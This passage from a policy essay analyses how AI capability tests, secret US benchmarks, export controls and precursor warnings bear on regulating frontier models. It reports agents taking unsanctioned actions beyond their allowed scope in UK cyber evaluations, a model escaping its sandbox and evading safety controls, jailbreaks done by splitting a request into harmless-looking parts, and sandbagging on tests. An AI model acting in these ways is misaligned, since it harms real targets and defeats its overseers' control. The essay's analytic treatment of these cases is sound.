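The tiers make cheating easier. DeepSeek-V3 would have to drop from 55% to about 29% on GPQA, hardly better than guessing, to get below GPT-4o's overall score through that test alone. A drop that large would look suspicious. It would need to lose only 12 points on MMLU-Pro to leave after the first step. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which also scored above GPT-4o overall, would need to lose fewer than four. An authority could make cheating riskier by running all the tests on a random sample of the models that leave early.

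### The American classified benchmark

A secret test would prevent much of this, because developers could not train on its questions or aim just below an unknown pass mark. The American design relies on secrecy throughout, although its stated purpose is national security. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models have reached that threshold after consulting other officials.

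The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on meets the definition. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come before public release, though press reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order states that it creates no licence requirement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a previous draft allowed 90 days, and one early version would have made the scheme mandatory.

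The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that government systems would hold sensitive details about many models, which would make those systems a target for attackers.

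The government completed the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

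Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites attendees who said that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more accurate but leaves less time to act on them, and it does not address internal use before the review.

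The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on grounds of safety. According to the same sources, nothing in the framework restricts an open model after its release. Yet nobody can withdraw such a model if the first assessment was wrong. The capability score proposed for the EU would cover DeepSeek-V3, whereas the American framework would exclude any open-weight model, however capable.

The NSA still wants wide coverage. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported at the end of August that the agency was taking a key role in the testing programme, but that its deputy director would not name the participating companies. Because the threshold is also secret, outsiders cannot check whether the agency applies it consistently.

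### The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

While officials were still writing the framework, the government restricted access to three models by other means.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires permission before any foreign national may use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5; Anthropic disables both | Export control |
| 26 June | Selected American organisations may use Mythos 5 again | Partial easing of the control |
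| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government | Government request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | End of the control |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | None needed |

Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with additional safeguards for public use. The government imposed the export control after a partner company found what the government described as a way around those safeguards that gave users Mythos's abilities. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the workarounds were simple and that similar ones existed for other public models. The export control formally covered only foreign nationals, but these included some Anthropic employees, and the company shut off both models for all customers.

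The department had imposed the rule in a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* called the rule the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations so far and reported that it raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. To end the rule, Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models.

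OpenAI faced no comparable order, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that it delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The government did not act under the executive order in either case. The order was only days old when the first case began, and it gave the government no power to stop a release. But the cases show that a company that declines a voluntary review risks government intervention by other means. They also show a limit of sorting models by capability. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ mainly in their safeguards, so a test of the underlying model would give the same result for both, but a weakness in those safeguards prompted the ban.

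### Secret or published criteria

There are good reasons to keep a cyber test secret. The main one, which Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* despite criticizing the scheme, is that a public test would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Realistic test tasks may also contain working attack methods. Finally, secrecy protects the test from contamination and from developers who would tune their models to it.

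These reasons apply most strongly to the test questions, less to the threshold and hardly at all to the rules of the process. A government can explain, without revealing any exploits, who decides, what kinds of ability count and how a developer may challenge the result. Hickok objects that the order provides for no unclassified reports to Congress and no role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Smaller companies and independent researchers therefore cannot find out how officials set the threshold. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who considers secret, voluntary rules unfit for such an important technology.

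Secrecy also gives larger companies an advantage, because they can prepare for rules that their smaller rivals haven't seen. Officials briefed companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on the draft in August. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition from left and right wanted the framework published.

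Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from correcting the test. If the NSA's benchmark contained as many faulty tasks as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold because the test scored its successful attacks as failures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticises the order because the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre offers little public evidence to compare with the NSA's results. By November it had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

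The federation proposes to keep the test classified but bring in assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The standards agency NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The assessors could find faulty tasks without making the tasks public, though they too would depend on the government for funding. They would also have little time to do this, because the review would last at most 30 days.

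The administration has since turned to outside auditors under a separate, voluntary accord on safety controls, which six technology companies signed in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a lighter approach than the June order. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Such an auditor could check a company's controls, but would need access to the classified benchmark to check the NSA's designations.

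## Why capability alone does not settle danger

A capability test measures what a model can do under good conditions. Danger also depends on what the model tends to do on its own, who can use it, which safeguards hold, how many people it reaches and how strong its targets' defences are. The EU's AI Act covers most of these factors. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, the Act links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and mentions autonomy, access to tools, release strategy and the possibility of removing safeguards.

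### How the factors combine

When someone misuses a model deliberately, the factors roughly multiply:

$$H = N \times a \times s \times (p_1 - p_0) \times h$$

Here $H$ is the expected additional harm and $N$ is the number of users. $a$ is the share of users who attempt a given attack, and $s$ is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. $p_1$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, $p_0$ is the chance without it, and $h$ is the harm from one success. A model's capability appears only in $p_1$, which also depends on the target's defences.

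Two hypothetical models are equally good at breaking into computers. Model A runs on its developer's servers, with safeguards that stop nine out of ten attempts. Model B has open weights, and attackers have removed its safeguards.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10 million |
| Attempted attacks (one user in 100,000) | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 10 | 100 |
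| Success rate with the model, and without it | 30%, 10% | 30%, 10% |
| Additional successful attacks | 2 | 20 |

A capability test would give both models the same score, but B leads to ten times as many additional attacks. If software makers fixed most of the flaws involved and the success rate with either model fell to 12%, the totals would drop to 0.2 for A and 2 for B. If B's developer had kept the weights private and given only 1,000 people access without safeguards, the expected number of attempts would be 0.01, even if those people were no more trustworthy than the public.

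The formula is a simplification. Attackers who can't get past one model's safeguards may switch to another, and a more capable model may attract more attackers. The formula also leaves out harm that no user intended.

### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two models have identical weights, according to Anthropic's test report, *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and computer security, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to vetted people and organisations. At launch, these were certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

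Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks work in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and flags any conversation that seems to involve computer security. A separate model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The safeguards triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tests. A regulator could tell the two apart only by testing the products, not the weights, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

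The difference lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit (a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw) from Fable alone. But in ten sessions, its testers obtained useful pieces by splitting an attack into requests that looked harmless. In four of those sessions, they assembled a working exploit with help from a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results on their own, in which case Fable added little. Even so, a workaround for the previous version, Fable 5, had prompted the American export controls in June.

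Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Fable 5.1 blocks harmless security tasks more often than Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, because the company chose a wider safety margin for the stronger model.

Developers can also change who has access over time. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, describes the limited distribution of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from early April 2026. Only selected and vetted partners could use it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Mondaq, the aim was to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Two months later, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was released to the public, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5.

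One of Anthropic's tests illustrates why a head start can help. Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit from known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser in 245 of 250 trials. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already repaired those flaws in version 148, and the test left out the browser's sandbox (a barrier that confines a program) and other defences. Mythos 5.1 therefore achieved its 98% success rate against an outdated browser without its usual protection. How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people install the repairs.

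### Dual use

An ability is dual-use if it serves both harmful and beneficial purposes. Finding software flaws is an example. Programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and they often write an input that triggers it, to confirm that it is real and later to check the repair. An attacker begins with the same steps. A test of flaw-finding records whether the model found the flaw, so the result doesn't show whether a user would repair it or use it to break in.

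A regulator might hope to separate the two uses by testing a later stage of an attack. Anthropic's results show that models equally good at finding flaws can differ widely in exploiting them:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding at least a crash in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Taking over the program's control flow in the same test (number of cases) | 4 | 13 | 17 |
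| Building a working exploit from known Firefox flaws | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The three models look equally dangerous if we consider only the first row. The other two rows are closer to what an attacker needs, but defenders write exploits too, for example to show which of a hundred flaws needs repair first. So no capability score completely separates defence from attack, although regulators can learn more about the danger from an exploitation score than from a discovery score.

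Anthropic tries to separate defenders from attackers by the kind of code they provide. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that most users receive. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. The rule is rough because attackers can also download open-source code, and Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary.

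### General ability and dangerous ability

In 2026 dangerous abilities diverged somewhat from general ability, which makes them harder for a regulator to infer from one general score. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the leading models of 2026 have stayed close to that line. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the newest models were ahead of the trend on its cyber tasks.

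Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is small, given that AISI has only 95 tasks across four levels of difficulty, but both are well ahead of the other two models.

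General ability is still some guide to a model's cyber skills. According to The Decoder, AISI regards the attack skills as a by-product of broader improvement in programming and autonomy, and two companies reached this level within weeks of each other. A regulator looking for models with strong cyber skills would do well to start with the most capable general models, but could not use general scores to predict how large the next jump in those skills will be.

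One reason is that a general index averages over many fields, so a jump in one field hardly moves the index. Another is that small gains in the success rate per step compound into a large gain over a long attack, as in the earlier 20-step example. AISI's simulated intrusion into a company network has 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, which on the same assumptions corresponds to a success rate of about 95% per step. At 90% per step, a model would complete the attack only about 3% of the time.

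### A biology trial with novices

In biology the opposite can happen, and a model that scores well on tests can give people little practical help. The main evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet.

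Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the whole process, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have ruled out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

The secondary results, by contrast, slightly favor the participants with language models. Of those participants, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest reduction in a novice's chances and more than a doubling of them.

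The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, despite the models' high scores on biology tests. Its results cannot be assumed to hold for later models, which may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment, or for users with more training. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. That judgement is based on the company's own evaluations and concerns a different kind of user, so it does not contradict the trial. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Repeating the tasks with newer models would show whether the gap between test scores and laboratory success is closing.

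### Narrow biology models

Some models matter for biological risk even though they would fail any general capability test. A biological-sequence model, for example, learns from DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so it can't answer a history question or write a program. But it may help a trained biologist design a molecule with a desired property, much as the drug-discovery system mentioned earlier produced thousands of toxic candidates.

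The lower threshold for such models in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general one. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, shows what this meant in practice. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the usual formula gives

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

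Evo 2's training compute is over twenty times the order's biological threshold, but less than a quarter of the EU's general threshold and about a fortieth of California's. The order was no longer in force when Evo 2 was released, and the states that adopted its general threshold did not adopt its biological one.

A lower compute threshold for biological sequence models makes sense because they can lead their field with far less compute than a chatbot needs, but it is still a crude filter. To limit misuse, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. A model trained on those viruses with the same compute could be much more dangerous, yet both models would fall on the same side of a compute threshold.

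General models are also starting to do this kind of work. Anthropic's tests for its higher biological threshold include designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells will package correctly. If general models become good at such work, they could combine a specialist's design skills with a chatbot's ability to explain laboratory methods, and more people could use the result.

### What models tend to do

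Propensity matters most for agents, which can take many steps before a person checks their work. In 2026, testers repeatedly saw agents exceed their permissions, and some models did so more often than others.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in one AISI cyber evaluation. The instructions told the agents which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope. Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no harm. OpenAI attributed two of the 19 to its own model. Calculating a rate for each model would also require the number of attempts.

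The set-up made such behaviour more likely, because AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, therefore found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". This is a fair criticism of the test, but the agents still crossed a stated boundary, and customers will also give agents internet access.

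Which model looks worse can depend on the test. In a simulation that the UK AI Security Institute reported in late September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a victim through software it relies on. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, describes a different simulation with the opposite result, in which Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

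A more capable model is not necessarily more prone to dangerous behavior. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at cyberattacks as Mythos 5, but in Anthropic's audit it was significantly less likely to reach outside its sandbox when its task was impossible to complete inside. The audit is limited because Anthropic ran it on its own model, used Mythos 5 as the judge, and acknowledges that simulated situations may not unfold as real ones would. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated a minor incident.

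Capability forecasts don't predict whether an agent will overstep its limits. A capability score measures whether a model succeeds when it is trying to, and success tends to improve as developers add compute and data. Overstepping depends on which behaviour the agent's training rewarded, how clearly its instructions state those limits, and what it has access to. A developer can change what training rewards between two versions with almost the same compute, so there is no reason to expect overstepping to change smoothly as compute grows. Capability does limit how much damage an overstep can do, since an agent can't cause harm by breaking into a server if it lacks the skill to do so.

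Rare behaviour can still matter in a widely used model. Anthropic found through internal monitoring that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, which could still mean nearly 100 cases per million outputs.

### Adding safety benchmarks and reach

Two studies propose ways to account for more of these factors when deciding which models pose systemic risk. They belong to the same Joint Research Centre series as the general capability score and, like it, are not Commission policy.

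In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour such as giving dangerous instructions or deceiving a user. All general-purpose models would first take cheap capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a capability threshold would then take more expensive tests for particular risks. So would models intended for sensitive areas such as medical diagnosis, regardless of their capability.

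The study does not make clear whether a model would need to meet both triggers or only one. If both are necessary, the rule would produce fewer false alarms but would still miss a model with modest abilities but a dangerous tendency. If one is enough, the rule could catch that model, provided the quick tests or the intended use brought it to the second stage. Vanschoren wants safety benchmarks to identify harmful models regardless of general ability, which fits the second reading better.

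Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks. A survey that Vanschoren cites lists 144 of them, but many cover only a narrow issue or use questions written by a language model, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyber risks are fairly advanced, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Some of the study's examples, such as METR's time horizon, measure capability rather than safety. A good result for a model with safeguards is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because users can remove its safeguards.

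The second proposal concerns reach, which Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This excludes people who only read an article that a chatbot wrote. The AI Act already gives reach some weight by presuming that a model has a high impact on the internal market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

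Röttger and colleagues describe harms that do not require advanced capabilities. A chatbot might favour one side of a political question or repeat a stereotype. If this changed the mind of one user in a thousand, a chatbot with 5,000 users would influence five people and one with 50 million would influence 50,000. Röttger and colleagues consider such harms less severe than those from frontier capabilities, and do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they are almost certain that these harms are already occurring through ordinary use.

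Companies that offer access to models would report monthly how many people used each one, counting only those who sent more than a small number of requests. Regulators would add up the figures across companies, because a firm that connects to a model through a programming interface may count as a single user while serving thousands of its own customers. The researchers expect that the duty to report might begin at thousands of users, and that a model's reach might count towards systemic risk once the model affects millions of people. Downloads and surveys could not replace these reports, since downloads don't show how many people use a model and most people don't know which version they are using.

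Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act would allow such a reporting duty, and they acknowledge objections to using reach as a criterion. It would extend the strictest rules to widely used but weaker models, stretch the regulator's expertise and perhaps distract from the most severe risks. The existing duties also fit poorly, since protecting a model's weights from theft does nothing about political bias. Wide reach may be a better reason to test a model for bias than to apply every duty meant for frontier models.

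### The argument from deployment

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in criticizing the sorting of AI systems by capability. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that danger depends mostly on how people deploy a model and how well society defends itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. The text of such an email may be indistinguishable from an ordinary business message, and the harm comes from the link or attachment that the criminal adds. The model has no access to that link or attachment, so training can't make it reliably refuse phishing requests without also refusing legitimate ones. Email filters and browsers do have access. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to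 be outside the model, and would rather make society more resilient than try to keep capabilities from people who would misuse them. They also distinguish capability from power, because a capable model can do little damage if the organisation that deploys it limits its access and checks its actions.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports the view that capability alone does not determine how dangerous a system is. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ because of the controls around the model, and an updated browser defeats exploits that work against an old one. In AISI's evaluation, the agents could reach real targets because the testers had connected them to the internet.

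Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker where defences are slow or nobody controls the deployment. A software maker may repair a flaw in days, but hospitals and power companies can take months to install the repair, and a new pathogen has no equally quick fix. Each user of an open-weight model decides what access and oversight it gets. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that outside defences then matter even more, since the model will spread anyway. But defenders need to know before it spreads that their defences need strengthening, and measured capability is one of the few early signals. Project Glasswing depended on that signal, because Anthropic could give defenders a head start only after recognising what Mythos Preview could do.

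*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and reviewed by researchers, suggests a standard that fits both positions. Under this standard, safety measures should depend on whether a new capability changes existing risks, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security or by weakening safeguards in biology. To apply it, a regulator would need to know how fast organisations repair their software and how carefully companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, in addition to the model's scores.

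## Early warning before a dangerous capability appears

Developers of frontier models try to predict a dangerous ability before any of their models has it. They usually test for a precursor capability, a lesser ability that they expect to appear first. A company worried about models that could break into well-defended networks might test whether its current model can break into poorly defended ones. If it can, the company needs stronger safeguards before it trains a better model.

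*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides the method into steps. The developer works out how a future model could cause harm and picks abilities that should appear before the model can cause it. The developer then designs proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for those abilities, and tries to get its current model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer stops training or release until it has taken enough precautions. The method requires abilities to appear in a known order, with enough time between them for the developer to act, but unlike a scaling-law forecast, it doesn't require a curve that predicts the next model's score.

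### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

Large developers use documents called safety frameworks to link capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards for each, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

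Under an early version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic tested its models at each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. If the compute used in training runs grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold, and a test is due about every seven months. A later version let the company deploy or store a model with standard safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold.

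Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause in its original form. The latest version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It relies mainly on Risk Reports, in which the company argues how dangerous its models are, and on a roadmap of goals for safeguards. The policy still includes capability thresholds, but Anthropic revises them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

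OpenAI (2023) included forecasting among the aims of its first Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a capability reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. Reaching High therefore also serves as a warning of Critical. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the 2025 document gave no details of the tests and had not yet specified what OpenAI would do about a Critical model.

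The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls the dangerous level a Critical Capability Level. The company's early warning tests use a separate, lower alert threshold. A model that reaches this threshold might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must sort risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Each developer chooses its own trigger points for quick tests, such as a period of time, an amount of training compute or a stage of development, and must justify the choice. Developers must also include a safety margin when they decide how much risk is acceptable.

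### How large the margin must be

A margin is large enough if the dangerous ability takes longer to arrive than the developer takes to notice the precursor and build safeguards:

$$G \geq I + B$$

Here $G$ is the time between the precursor and the dangerous ability, $I$ is the interval between tests, and $B$ is the time needed to build the safeguards. The whole interval counts because the precursor may appear the day after a test and go undetected until the next one. A developer that tests every three months and needs five months to build safeguards needs $G$ to be at least eight months.

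Five months may be optimistic. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. The goal covered its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months and almost three months ahead of its target date. Anthropic had warned that progress would be hard to predict. A developer that relies on a margin therefore has to forecast its own work on safeguards as well as the growth of the dangerous ability.

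Estimates of that growth changed a great deal between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the UK's AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its 2026 estimate was 4.7 months. If an ability doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{8/d}$ during an eight-month margin. The last column of the table assumes that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete cyber tasks that take a skilled human six hours:

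| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Task length at which the alarm must go off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (2025 estimate) | 2-fold | 3 hours |
| 4.7 months (2026 estimate) | 3.3-fold | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 3 months (hypothetical) | 6.3-fold | 57 minutes |

If a developer had set its alarm at three hours based on the 2025 estimate, and its models had then improved at the 2026 rate, they would have reached six hours only 4.7 months after the alarm. Later models exceeded both of AISI's trends, so even an alarm at 1 hour 50 minutes may have been too late.

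Testing more often would help only a little. Even with continuous tests, the developer in this example would need five months to build safeguards, and the ability would slightly more than double in that time on the 4.7-month doubling trend. A lower alarm threshold gives the developer more time but means acting on weaker models, most of which are harmless. Preparing safeguards before the alarm goes off avoids both problems if the developer knows what kind of safeguard it will need.

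The remaining option is to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei attributed the delay of at least six weeks to a higher safety standard, not to an incident.

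An ability that doubles every 4.7 months grows by about 23% in six weeks. That is a modest gain in margin compared with how fast Anthropic was moving. A review by METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the growth of a dangerous ability sped up as much, a margin that used to last eight months would last four.

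### What precursor testing assumes

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart listed seven assumptions behind forecasts based on precursors and concluded that developers could not rigorously justify several of them. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports a halt to frontier development, but their objections do not depend on that position.

The method assumes that a model cannot gain the dangerous ability without first gaining the precursor. If it can, the warning may never come. Barnett and Thiergart accept that the order is sometimes predictable. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Other predictions are closer to guesses. A developer might expect any model that helps to make a toxin to be able to answer questions about laboratory methods, but a specialised biology model could design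 the toxin and fail every question. Developers can search older models for exceptions to the expected order. One exception would disprove the assumption, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it, because there have been so few generations of frontier models.

The precursor also has to appear early enough to give warning. Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), distinguishes two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor sooner than expected and appear between two tests, or a single improvement may produce both abilities at once.

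The earlier example of tasks with many steps shows how short the gap between a precursor and a dangerous ability can be. When accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%, a model goes from completing just over a third of 20-step attacks to completing just over a third of 100-step attacks. A developer that used the 20-step attack as a precursor would have to react before accuracy per step rose another four percentage points. Developers could test copies saved during earlier training runs to measure how much training separated two abilities that have already appeared, but the result may not hold for abilities that no model has yet.

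Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model that can't do the proxy also can't do the dangerous task. Developers could check this by giving the proxy to people who have the real skill. If an experienced penetration tester, who breaks into networks to find their weaknesses, fails the proxy but gets into a realistic practice network by another route, a model might do the same. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers with enough expert knowledge may be able to justify their proxies for misuse by people. They see no way to justify proxies for models acting on their own, which may find methods that no human would use.

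Proxies can also set off an alarm too early. The biology trial with novices suggests this could happen with an alarm based only on question-and-answer tests.

Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On one part of the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An alarm set at 50% would not have gone off in the first test.

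A developer can check its elicitation by increasing the effort and seeing whether scores still rise, or by asking an outside team to beat its result. To assess misuse risk, testers only have to draw out more of the model's capabilities than attackers can. They have an advantage if they can fine-tune the model and switch off its safeguards while attackers cannot. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Even with it, they may not match a hostile government's specialists.

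No such standard exists for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that testers failed to find. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions can counter sandbagging where people know the solutions, as with known software flaws, but it cannot reveal an attack that nobody has thought of. Anthropic acknowledges similar limits in its August Risk Report, including that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes.

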